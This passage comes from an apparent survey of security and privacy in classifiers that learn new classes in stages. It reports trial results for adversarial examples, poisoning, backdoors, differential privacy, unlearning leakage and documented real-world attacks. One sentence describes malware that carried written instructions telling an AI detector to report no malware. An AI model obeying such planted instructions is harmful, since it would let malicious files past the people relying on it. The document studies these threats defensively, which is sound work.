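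The accuracy figures from these trials also don't measure how easily the stranger at the office door could pass as Ana, because all the test images belong to classes that the network has learned, and a stranger has no correct label among them. The experimenters count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, which covers the barred contractor's attack. The resulting success rate also limits how often an attacker with the same access could get one employee labelled as another, since a photograph that keeps its correct label under every allowed change can't be labelled "Ana" instead.

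Kim and Lee tested TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on CIFAR-100 against an attacker who has only an old snapshot of the classifier. The defences lowered the attack success rate, but in the example they highlight, FGSM images made using the ninth snapshot still succeeded nearly 50% of the time against the tenth. The same kind of attack had succeeded between 73% and 97% of the time against the undefended learning methods.

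For a rough comparison with direct attacks, dividing Cho and colleagues' accuracy under PGD by their clean accuracy implies that a direct attack succeeds on about 53% of the images that FLAIR+ classifies correctly and 72% of those that TABA does. Against some defended classifiers, an attacker with last month's version may therefore succeed almost as often as one with the current version.

Liu and colleagues tested four general defences against their fixed pattern, which aims at one chosen old class. Besides adversarial training, they tried transforming each image before classification, filtering noise out of the network's internal features, and smoothing, which adds random noise to an image and combines the answers. The target was "skyscraper", one of the easier classes to attack. These are the results on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

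| Defence | iCaRL, clean accuracy | iCaRL, attack success | Foster, clean accuracy | Foster, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.28 | 70.97 | 71.15 | 62.35 |
| Adversarial training | 61.57 | 41.26 | 58.30 | 51.26 |
| Input transformation | 37.95 | 52.69 | 32.78 | 38.45 |
| Feature denoising | 52.33 | 64.80 | 43.10 | 58.52 |
| Smoothing | 47.05 | 60.68 | 31.25 | 42.74 |

Only adversarial training on iCaRL lowered the attack's success by more points than it lowered clean accuracy. On Foster, a method that expands the network for new classes, adversarial training lowered both by about the same amount. Input transformation on Foster reduced the attack's success more than adversarial training did, but it also more than halved clean accuracy. As with forgetting, some of the apparent protection may come from the classifier no longer recognising the target class.

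The attacker could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the limit in Cho and colleagues' tests, so adversarial training may do better against subtler patterns. But Liu and colleagues don't report adapting the pattern to each defence. An attacker who knew about the smoothing, for example, could design a pattern that works on noisy images. An informed attacker may therefore succeed more often than the table shows.

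### Screening the data for an update

Adversarial training does not correct labels, so if a photograph is mislabelled, the network would learn the wrong label for both the photograph and its adversarially altered copy. An operator worried about poisoning therefore has to examine the data or the effects of an update.

The easiest check is to compare each label with the list of classes due in that stage. This would have caught Umer and Polikar's backdoor but would miss photographs of Ana labelled "Chloe" in March's batch. The operator could look for these by checking that all of Chloe's enrolment photographs resemble one another. But an attacker who supplied the entire set could make it consistent, and the experiments on poisoned updates did not test this resemblance check.

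*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* addresses a harder case, in which the attacker corrupts a small part of every stage's data and the operator no longer has the data from earlier stages. The defence combines purification with selective recovery. It must simultaneously keep the old classes, learn the new ones and avoid fitting the corrupted labels.

In *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), Umer and Polikar propose a different defence against their own kind of backdoor. The defender trains the network on a strong, visible pattern that can overpower the attacker's faint one. This relies on the attacker keeping the pattern faint to stay hidden. An attacker who knows of the defence could use a stronger pattern, especially if nobody looks at the photographs.

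An operator can also check a whole stage for poisoning. Pawlak and colleagues propose doing this with the stage's task vector, which is the network's weights after the stage minus its weights before. This seems best suited to attacks that corrupt most of a stage. A backdoor in 1% of the images might change the weights too little to be distinguished from normal learning.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse when any defence can succeed for methods that penalise changes to what the network has learned. They model attack and defence as a zero-sum game over a long series of stages. No defence succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed share of the stages and make the noise or the shift in the data as large as he likes. Intuitively, even if he poisons only one stage in ten, he can make that stage move the weights further than the nine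 clean stages can move them back.

Defence becomes possible if poisoned stages are infrequent or each attack is limited in size. For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose verifying stages against one another, which detects poisoning and reduces the accumulated bias. For limited attacks, they derive a defence that makes the model less sensitive to the poisoned features, and they prove that learning then converges faster. Crude checks on pixel values and labels are therefore worth having, even though a careful attacker can pass them, because they limit the damage each stage can do. However, the theory covers penalty methods, which barely work in class-incremental learning. Classifiers with replay buffers would need their own analysis.

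Backdoors are the hardest case, and Guo and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knows about them. They planted their lasting backdoor in a network trained with LwF on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to two general defences. One looks for a region of the image that controls the answer, and the other searches for possible triggers and adjusts the network to ignore them. The attack success rate was 90% without a defence, 89.5% with the first and 88% with the second. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 81% with the first and 79% with the second. They don't report how the defences perform against the same backdoor without the adaptation, so it's unclear how much the attacker gained from knowing about them. An operator who buys a ready-made network shouldn't take a clean result from such a scan as proof that the network is safe.

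### Checking every class before release

Because average accuracy can hide the loss of one class, the operator needs to compare the old and new snapshots class by class. The comparison should use the same test photographs for both. For Ana, let $b$ be the number of photographs that only the old snapshot gets right, and $c$ the number that only the new one gets right. If the update made no real difference, each of these changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least $b$ losses would be

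$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}$$

With six losses and no gains, $p$ is 1/64, or 1.6%, which looks convincing if the operator checks only Ana. If the operator checks fifty people at this threshold, the expected number of false alarms could be as high as 0.8 per update. Requiring ten losses and no gains lowers $p$ to about 0.1% and that number to at most 0.05.

The stricter threshold works only with enough test photographs. Han and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy on its first target by about 30 points. A fall of that size would add six errors if Ana had twenty test photographs, which is too few to raise the alarm, but twelve if she had forty, which is enough.

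Ordinary forgetting makes losses more common than gains even without an attack, so false alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests. The operator can compare the losses with those from earlier updates that nobody suspects. An alarm is evidence that the new version recognises Ana less well, but it doesn't by itself show whether poisoning or forgetting is the cause. The operator should hold back the release in either case, because Ana can't open the door. If the data turn out to be poisoned, the operator has to restore February's network and also remove March's images from the replay buffer.

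An attacker who knows about the check may try to pass it. Abbasi and colleagues' cautious attacker tried to preserve accuracy on the newest task while damaging old ones, with limited success. An attacker who had to preserve accuracy on every class could do little ordinary damage, but a backdoor would still pass the check. Keeping the test photographs secret should make it harder for an attacker to tune the poison to them. None of the poisoning experiments tested this defence against an attacker trying to beat it.

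The same procedure can cover altered inputs. For each old class, the operator would measure how often an attack causes its photographs to be assigned to another class, and how often an attack causes other people's photographs, including strangers', to be assigned to it. In the office, the second measurement requires fifty separate targeted attacks for every release. Cho and colleagues' comparison of LUCIR and FLAIR+ is a good reason to report results by class, or at least by the month in which people joined.

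The table lists each defence with the best evidence for it. Adversarial training can also make it easier to infer whose data was in the training set, a drawback the table omits.

| Defence | Attack addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR+ | Altered inputs, attacker has current weights | Cho and colleagues: 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, against 8.2% for adversarially trained iCaRL | Ten extra gradient computations per training step; low clean accuracy (38.0%) |
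| Score adjustment and selective storage | Altered inputs, attacker has current weights | Mi and colleagues: 30.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 26.7% without the changes | Clean accuracy of 64.3%, against 83.3% without adversarial training |
| TABA, FLAIR or FLAIR+ | Altered inputs, attacker has an old snapshot | Kim and Lee: lower attack success, but still nearly 50% in one case | As for other adversarial training |
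| Input transformation, feature denoising or smoothing | Fixed pattern aimed at one old class | Liu and colleagues: attack success fell by 4 to 24 points | 23 to 40 points of clean accuracy |
| Checking labels and consistency | Mislabelled update data | No trial; a label check would have caught Umer and Polikar's backdoor | A trusted list of classes for each stage, and staff time |
| Verifying stages against one another | Infrequent poisoning | Hu and Duan: theory and experiments for penalty methods | Can't succeed if the attacker poisons a fixed share of stages without limit |
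| General backdoor defences | Planted triggers | Guo and colleagues: attack success fell from 90% to 88% at best | 2 to 4 points of clean accuracy |
| Class-by-class comparison of snapshots | Poisoning that damages one class | No trial against an informed attacker | Separate test photographs of everyone, perhaps forty each |

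## Trials of privacy protections, and their conflict with robustness

The defences against steering don't hide whose records a classifier trained on, and adversarial training may make those records easier to detect. Privacy protections tend to lower accuracy, especially for small classes, and some of them make the classifier easier to steer.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Imagine that the clinic trains its skin classifier twice, once with the neighbour's photograph and once without it. If both runs tend to produce the same results, nobody can learn from the classifier whether she was a patient. Differential privacy puts a number on this. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

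$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values mean more privacy. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the limit on pixel changes in an attack.)

A membership test sorts the possible results into "member" and "non-member", so the definition limits every such test. Applying it to the "member" results gives the first limit below. Applying it to the "non-member" results, with the datasets swapped, gives the second:

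$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta,\qquad \mathrm{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta)$$

With a negligible $\delta$, the lower of the two limits works out as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest chance of membership after a "member" verdict, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
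| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The man with the photograph learns very little at $\varepsilon$ = 1, but at $\varepsilon$ = 8 the guarantee alone would permit an almost perfect test. These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them, but an operator who quotes $\varepsilon$ = 8 is relying on the weakness of known attacks rather than on the guarantee.

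The value of $\delta$ should also be well below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition of differential privacy, yet with 50,000 records and $\delta$ = 0.0005 it would expose about 25 of them.

The limits hold for every pair of datasets, including those an attacker has tampered with. Tramèr and colleagues' attack used mislabelled copies to reach a true-positive rate of 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the classifier's training had been differentially private at $\varepsilon$ = 1, no number of copies could have raised the true-positive rate above about 0.27% at the same false-positive rate.

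The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD. At each training step, the program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each photograph, shortens any gradient longer than $C$, adds them up and then adds random noise:

$$\tilde g=\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

An unusual photograph would normally have the most influence on the weights. Here its influence cannot exceed $C$, and the noise hides much of that influence, along with some of what the network should learn.

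### One photograph or one person

A record is usually one photograph, which suits the clinic if each patient supplies only one. At the office, Ana might have 40 photographs. The $\varepsilon$ for all 40 together is 40 times as large, so $\varepsilon$ = 1 per photograph guarantees practically no privacy for Ana as a person.

The operator could instead protect all of a person's photographs together, but then the door would stop working. Suppose a network that has never trained on Ana correctly names her from her photograph 2% of the time. With person-level protection at $\varepsilon$ = 1 and a negligible $\delta$, adding her photographs to the data can raise that rate by a factor of at most 2.7, to 5.4%. This limit follows from the definition of person-level protection, so better training methods won't help. Although a strong guarantee can hide one eczema patient among hundreds, it can't hide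 the only person in a class while the classifier still recognises her.

### Keeping account across updates

When a classifier is trained in stages, its overall privacy guarantee depends partly on whether the stages share records. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues address this in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* with what they call task-wise privacy. If each record appears in only one stage, and later stages take from earlier ones only what was released privately, the guarantee stays the same however many updates follow. If several stages use the same record, its privacy losses accumulate. By the simplest rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so ten uses at $\varepsilon$ = 1 give a total of 10, though more careful accounting can lower it.

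Replay therefore uses up more of the privacy budget with every update. When Tobaben and colleagues rebuilt an earlier private method that replays stored images, they had to count nine uses of the buffer over ten stages. Three of the four earlier private methods in their comparison also store the images in a buffer without any protection, since the privacy guarantee covers only the classifiers that the operator releases.

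Even the timing of an update can break the guarantee. If the clinic releases a new version only in months when it has new patients, each release reveals that it had at least one. Tobaben and colleagues therefore assume that the operator releases a classifier after every stage, including stages with no new data.

### Learning new classes privately

In *Differentially Private Continual Learning*, an early attempt to make generative replay private, Farquhar and Gal (2019) trained a private generator for each class and deleted the real images. Each generator trains on data from one stage, so privacy loss doesn't build up across stages. On Split MNIST, where the classifier had to choose among all ten digits, the method worked reasonably well at $\varepsilon$ = 1 and 2 per generator when 1% of the images were public. Without public images, it did much worse than non-private replay, even at $\varepsilon$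 = 5 and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, which they call excessively generous.

Tobaben and colleagues start from a large network that somebody else has already trained on public photographs, and store no images between stages. Their simpler method, the cosine classifier, never changes that network. For each class $o$, it adds up the network's feature vectors $f(x)$, scaled to length 1, and adds noise:

$$s_o=\sum_{x\in D_o}\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

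Adding or removing one photograph moves the sum by at most 1, which determines how much noise is needed. A new image gets the label of the class whose sum points in the most similar direction. Computing averages, as iCaRL does, would require the number of photographs in each class, and releasing that number privately would take more noise.

The other method is an ensemble of adapters. For each stage, the program uses DP-SGD to train a new last layer and a set of adjustments to the public network, amounting to 0.04% of its parameters. The classifier then gives the answer with the highest score from any stage's model.

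The list of classes needs its own protection, since a new entry can reveal a patient. The clinic can count the photographs in each class, add noise to the count and publish the class only if the noisy count is above a threshold. At $\varepsilon$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 10⁻⁷, this drops a class with fewer than 13 photographs at least 99% of the time. The clinic can instead use a public list fixed without looking at the data, such as a standard catalogue of diagnoses, and either drop photographs whose diagnosis isn't on the list or move them to a broader category.

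These are median final accuracies over five runs, in per cent, for ten stages of class-incremental learning. ImageNet-R contains 200 classes of drawings, paintings and other renditions. The public lists were 1,000 times as long as necessary. A list taken directly from the data is not private.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Method | List taken from data | List released with noise | Public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
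| Split-CIFAR-100 | 1 | Cosine classifier | 78.4 | 78.4 | 73.2 |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 1 | Adapter ensemble | 79.0 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 8 | Cosine classifier | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | 8 | Adapter ensemble | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Split-ImageNet-R | 1 | Cosine classifier | 33.3 | – | 10.1 |
| Split-ImageNet-R | 1 | Adapter ensemble | 33.3 | – | 27.8 |
| Split-ImageNet-R | 8 | Cosine classifier | 56.1 | 55.9 | 46.8 |
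| Split-ImageNet-R | 8 | Adapter ensemble | 64.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

At $\varepsilon$ = 1, a meaningful privacy guarantee, the cosine classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less than one percentage point below the 79.0% it reaches without noise. The small loss is probably due mostly to the public network, which already separates everyday objects well. ImageNet-R is less like the photographs that network was trained on, and the same guarantee lowers accuracy there from about 56% to 33%. Images of skin conditions may be harder still. The guarantee also doesn't protect people whose pictures were in the public network's training data.

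Strong privacy reduces accuracy more when a classifier is trained in stages. On ImageNet-R, an adapter trained on all the data at once beat the ensemble by 4 points without privacy, 9 points at $\varepsilon$ = 8 and 23 points at $\varepsilon$ = 1. Each stage has only part of the data to outweigh the noise, so an operator who can update less often may get a more accurate classifier for the same $\varepsilon$.

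### Small classes and old classes

The noise harms small classes most because it is the same size for every class, while a sum over 500 similar photographs is much longer than a sum over 20. Tobaben and colleagues tested something close to this by spreading half of CIFAR-100's classes over several stages, so that each stage had only a few images of each. With noisy release of the list at $\varepsilon$ = 1, the cosine classifier's accuracy fell from 78.6% with the least spreading to 44.2% with the most. At $\varepsilon$ = 8, it stayed at about 79%. When classes are small, the program has to use more of its privacy budget on the list or lose those classes.

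Old classes can also lose accuracy as noise accumulates. With a public list, the cosine classifier has to update every class at every stage, because skipping a class would reveal that no data for it had arrived, and each update adds fresh noise. A January class with no new photographs has therefore had noise added ten times by the tenth stage, and the total is typically $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as the noise from one update. This accounts for the drop from 78.4% to 73.2% in the table. Releasing the list with noise avoids the problem, since the program then updates a class only when its label is released.

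Forgetting also got somewhat worse. On CIFAR-100, with updates to every class at every stage, the cosine classifier's average forgetting rose from 6.0 points without noise to 9.9 at $\varepsilon$ = 1. These figures average over whole stages, so an operator who adopts private training also needs the class-by-class comparison of snapshots.

### Learning without stored photographs

Many methods avoid the replay buffer but make no formal promise about privacy. Honda, in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2026), uses an adversarial attack to replace the missing photographs. In the March update, the program takes new photographs whose features are already fairly close to Ana's average and alters them until February's network places them closer still. Each step is

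$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2^2}$$

where $L$ is the distance between the image's features and a slightly randomised copy of Ana's average. The new network then learns to give the same old-class outputs as February's network on these images, as in LwF. They look like March's photographs with visible noise, but they exercise the part of the network that recognises Ana. The program makes them as it trains and never stores them.

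When the classes of CIFAR-100 were learned in ten stages of ten, the final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 49.2% for LwF and 53.3% for the best rival method. Training on all the data at once reached 78.7%.

Ana's photographs are no longer on disk, but a thief would still find the average of her features, a covariance matrix that describes how her photographs vary around it, and the previous network. If Ana is the only person in her class, that average is close to a face template, and Rahimi and colleagues cite work that turns templates back into faces. The covariances for 90 classes take up 94 megabytes. Honda compresses them to 3 megabytes and loses about 0.2 points of accuracy, but the compression doesn't protect privacy. Honda doesn't test any privacy attack. The cosine classifier stores similar summaries, but with noise that provides a privacy guarantee Honda's summaries lack.

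### A protection that depends on a secret

Milani takes another route in *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification*. The system recognises 119 people from the motion of the phones they carry, and learns them in four stages. Each stage $k$ has a secret code $s_k$, a random sequence of +1s and −1s. The network multiplies its features $h$ by the code before classifying them:

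$$m=s_k\odot h$$

Someone without the code gets scrambled features and unreliable answers. After the last stage, without replay, a membership test on the ordinary network had an area under the curve of 54% to 58%, depending on the stage. With codes, it was 49% to 52%, which is close to chance.

The improvement is small because the test was already weak. Milani also reports equal error rates, the error rate at which an attack misses members as often as it wrongly flags non-members. These suggest a much bigger improvement, from 21.2% to 48.8% for the first group of people. But the 21.2% rate conflicts with the reported area under the curve of 57.0%. An attack with that equal error rate finds 78.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 21.2%, so its area under the curve must be at least 0.788 × 0.788, or 62%.

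These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know the code, and the protection depends on that. Every authorised user needs the code, so at the clinic an outside doctor who wanted to check on a neighbour would already have it. The code also comes from a seed of only four bytes, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Anybody with a copy of the network and the generator could probably try them all and see which one makes the network give a confident prediction for someone whose data it was trained on. If the code leaks, every version that used it loses its protection, whereas a differentially private classifier keeps its guarantee even if the attacker knows exactly how the operator trained it.

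Supplying the right code also identifies for the network which stage a person belongs to, so accuracy might be lower at a door where the system has to infer the stage.

### Deleting a record on request

A patient may ask the clinic to remove her photograph. The cleanest method is to retrain without it, but a clinic that has discarded January's data can't do that. Deleting old photographs to protect privacy therefore makes it harder to remove their influence later. The clinic would also have to clear the photograph from the replay buffer, recompute any class averages that include it and destroy old snapshots.

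Deleting some training data can make the remaining data easier to recognise as training data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports that an existing membership test recognised 80% of the remaining CIFAR-10 training images before a deletion and 91% afterwards (93% in another table), even though the model was fully retrained without the deleted images. On three other image datasets, the rate rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on fewer examples fits them more closely.

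These percentages are true-positive rates reported without false-positive rates, so part of the rise could come from a test that labels more images as members, whether or not they are. A new attack provides more convincing evidence. It compares the classifier before and after the deletion and sorts images into deleted, remaining and never used. Its F1 score on CIFAR-100 was 80%, compared with about 33% for guessing, and it worked best on networks that had overfitted. All these networks were trained in a single stage, so the effect of a deletion between stages remains untested.

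The same paper tried several defences on a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Attack's F1 score, % | Accuracy on new images, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Return only the label | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

The paper recommends dropout as the best compromise. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training, but it does not guarantee protection against a better attack. Differential privacy reduced this attack almost to guessing even at $\varepsilon$ = 5, where the mathematical limit on an attack's success is nearly useless, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points. This loss may have been so much larger than the cosine classifier's because this network had no public pre-training.

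### Does robustness cost privacy?

Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in 2019 that adversarially trained classifiers are more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones. A survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), still presents this as the accepted view. It adds that leakage grows with robustness, and that the problem affects both defences with a mathematical proof of robustness and those that have only been tested.

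A plausible reason is that adversarial training fits the network to each training photograph and to altered versions of it. If the resulting resistance carries over only partly to new photographs, an attacker can submit altered copies of the neighbour's picture and see how well the classifier resists the changes. It should resist them better if the picture was in its training data. The adversarially trained networks that Mi and colleagues built had overfitted the few images in their replay buffers, so in staged training the people in the buffer could be the most exposed. This is a prediction, because neither Mi and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues measured leakage.

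Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found a similar conflict for a different kind of leak in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They studied attackers who have a face classifier's weights and try to reconstruct what each person looks like, and measured success by how often a separate network recognised the right person in the reconstruction. Three existing defences made reconstruction harder but also made the classifier easier to fool with adversarial examples. The relationship was almost linear. Lowering the attacker's success by one percentage point reduced accuracy on adversarial examples by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on how large a change the adversarial attack could make.

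To check that robustness made reconstruction easier, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They trained the network to rely on faint patterns that help it classify but that people can't interpret and that are easy to disturb. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. The likely explanation is that a robust network has to rely on features such as the shape of a face, which an attacker can turn back into a picture.

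For the office, where every class is a person, reconstruction is a more serious threat than membership inference, because most people already know who works there. An operator who hardens the door against strangers may make it easier for somebody with the weights to recover Ana's face. A defence that passes a test for one of these leaks can still fail badly on the other. Torp and colleagues gave every training image a random label and trained until the network had memorised nearly all of them, and reconstruction failed. A membership test would presumably have worked very well, since the network could give those labels only to images it had trained on.

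All of this evidence comes from classifiers that trained once.

### Does privacy cost robustness?

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one training record, but not the effect of changing the image at the door, so a classifier with strong privacy may still mistake a stranger for Ana. It also limits poisoning, but the limit weakens quickly as poisoned records are added. At $\varepsilon$ = 1, if an outcome has a 1% chance with clean data, one poisoned photograph can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the limit is almost useless. Umer and Polikar's backdoor used 1% of each later task's data, which is more than five photographs for any task with over 500.

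The private methods for staged learning may also have a weakness. The cosine classifier relies on a public network that never changes, which an attacker can download. With a photograph of Ana, he could alter his own picture until its features point in the same direction as hers, without access to the office's classifier. Updates wouldn't disrupt this attack as drift disrupted those in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Tobaben and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples, so we can't tell from their results how easy this would be.

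An operator can in principle combine adversarial training with DP-SGD. An attacked version of a photograph depends only on that photograph and the current network, so DP-SGD can shorten its gradient and add noise as usual, and the privacy guarantee still holds. Song, Shokri and Mittal's finding is about what networks tend to do without such a guarantee. Combining the two methods would reduce accuracy, because adversarial training and noise each lower it.

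In staged training, the replay buffer creates the harder conflict between privacy and robustness. FLAIR+ and Mi and colleagues' method both depend on stored images, but each replay of an image weakens that image's privacy guarantee, and the buffer itself has no such guarantee. An operator could try replaying synthetic images from a private generator instead, though Farquhar and Gal's results on simple digits aren't encouraging.

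Cho et al. and Mi et al. report accuracy under attack but do not report leakage, and Tobaben et al. report a privacy guarantee without accuracy under attack. A direct comparison would require training the same classifier in stages four times: with adversarial training, with differential privacy, with both, and with neither. The results for each class would include accuracy under AutoAttack and the true-positive rate of a membership test at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

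## Evidence from deployed systems, and the duties of their operators

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors have to get their own access to the classifiers they attack, whereas attackers in an experiment have whatever access the experimenter gives them. Most public accounts of real attacks describe simple tricks that don't use gradients.

### Attacks seen in use

The clearest account of poisoning concerns Gmail's spam filter. Spammers reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the next version of the filter would learn to let it through. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, wrote that there were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers needed only email accounts and the "not spam" button that every user has. Bursztein doesn't say whether any attempt succeeded, so the harm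 is unknown. The attacks targeted a class the filter had already learned, but the filter wasn't adding new classes.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2020 case that is closer to an attack on one old class among many. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to make many variants of a single file and uploaded them to VirusTotal, where anyone can submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. According to an earlier version of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several companies started labelling the files as that family even though most of them wouldn't run. The uploader had put junk into an existing class without access to any company's classifier. The recorded harm is a polluted dataset, and the case doesn't mention any missed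 infections. Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why.

Criminals have also altered inputs to keep classifiers from recognizing them as known classes. In 2022, Norton's researchers found phishing sites with hand-altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The attackers, who controlled only their own web pages, fooled the image classifier that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the sites anyway.

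The largest losses in these cases come from attacks on face recognition. MITRE describes two people in China who hijacked the camera feed to a tax office's face recognition service and collected $77 million through a fake company. Pixel-level attacks need this kind of access to the camera feed. In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million after getting past the identity service ID.me. He made driving licences with other people's details and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie.

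In the California case, the face comparison was probably correct, since the same man was in both pictures. The licence was false, so a classifier with perfect prediction integrity would still have accepted him. He already had the stolen identities when he reached the face check, so the false acceptance didn't cause that loss of privacy. Neither case involved a class that an update had added.

Many of the cases that MITRE dates to 2025 and 2026 concern chatbots and AI agents. In one attempt to evade malware detection, a prototype contained written instructions telling an AI detector to report no malware. The security company Check Point found that the instructions didn't work on the models it tested.

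### Demonstrations by researchers

The best-documented attack on a commercial malware classifier was a 2019 demonstration by researchers at Skylight Cyber. They found that adding certain strings of text to a malicious file made Cylance's antivirus product classify it as harmless. The strings came from a game that the classifier was biased towards. The researchers needed a copy of the product and time to analyse it, but anyone who knew the strings could then use them without rewriting the malware.

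In Skylight's account, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The modified files included well-known malware families such as Zeus, but the classifier only labeled files as malicious or benign. Neither account reports that criminals used the bypass.

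Cylance released a patch within three days and said such models "require periodic retraining". CERT expected the patch to stop attacks using the published strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. An operator therefore can't assume that the next update will fix this kind of vulnerability.

Other demonstrations show how attackers could get access to models. In 2025, the company Skyld extracted models from the Google Photos app for Android, which gave it the white-box access that FGSM and PGD require. Researchers at Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private stores of software images on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders write to them. The stores contained more than 1,000 AI models, some of which an attacker could have copied or replaced.

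MITRE labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise", but an incident can be the work of a researcher rather than a criminal. In one incident, an outside researcher got into a code repository belonging to the face recognition company Clearview AI, which held keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples. Reaching the videos didn't require fooling a classifier, and MITRE points out that somebody with access to training data could also cause misclassifications. Poor access control can therefore endanger both privacy and integrity.

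None of these cases, whether by criminals or researchers, is known to involve a class-incremental classifier.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal unpublished attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Three described altered inputs, though two of them doubted that the event was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. In one poisoning case, employees of a partner firm felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

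Most of the other 19 answers were too vague to classify or described data breaches, so the headline figure is a poor estimate of how common such attacks are. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses a similarly broad question about whether people have encountered a machine learning security issue during a project. A "yes" could refer to an attack, a leak or a software fault.

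Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access. The table compares their answers with the access that the laboratory attacks need. The range in the third row is an estimate, because the survey category that includes 2,500 queries runs from 1,000 to 100,000.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Practitioners whose systems allow it, % |
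|---|---|---|
| Altered input, computed from the current weights | To submit inputs and read the weights | 4.1 |
| Altered input, made without the weights | To submit inputs | 34.6 |
| Measuring the distance to the boundary from labels alone | About 2,500 queries per image | 17–24 |
| Membership inference | To submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3 |
| Poisoning | To reach the training data | 6.6 |
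| Backdoor planted through the data | To reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7 |

The attack that Khan and colleagues tested requires access to the current weights, so it would be feasible against few of these systems. Membership inference, a privacy attack they didn't test, requires much less access and by this measure is feasible against about nine times as many.

These shares may be too low, because they count people who skipped a question as having closed systems and leave out employees, who were responsible for the one detailed case of poisoning. The survey also didn't ask whether outsiders could get old versions of a model. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, which is how Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor would enter a system. The shares could also be too high, because outsiders may be able to read "accessible" training data but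 not change it.

Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers can alter 10% to 30% of the training data, which they found to be rare in practice. That criticism applies less to classifiers that learn in stages. An outside supplier who provides 50 of the 500 images in an update controls 10% of that stage's data, even if the operator has used 50,000 images in total and the supplier's share of those is only 0.1%. Several attacks on staged learning also needed only 1%.

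*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) calls poisoning particularly relevant where operators continuously update a model with new data. The 2023 survey didn't ask how often practitioners updated their models, so there is no good estimate of how many deployed classifiers are continuously updated like the one at the office door.

### Why so few attacks are on record

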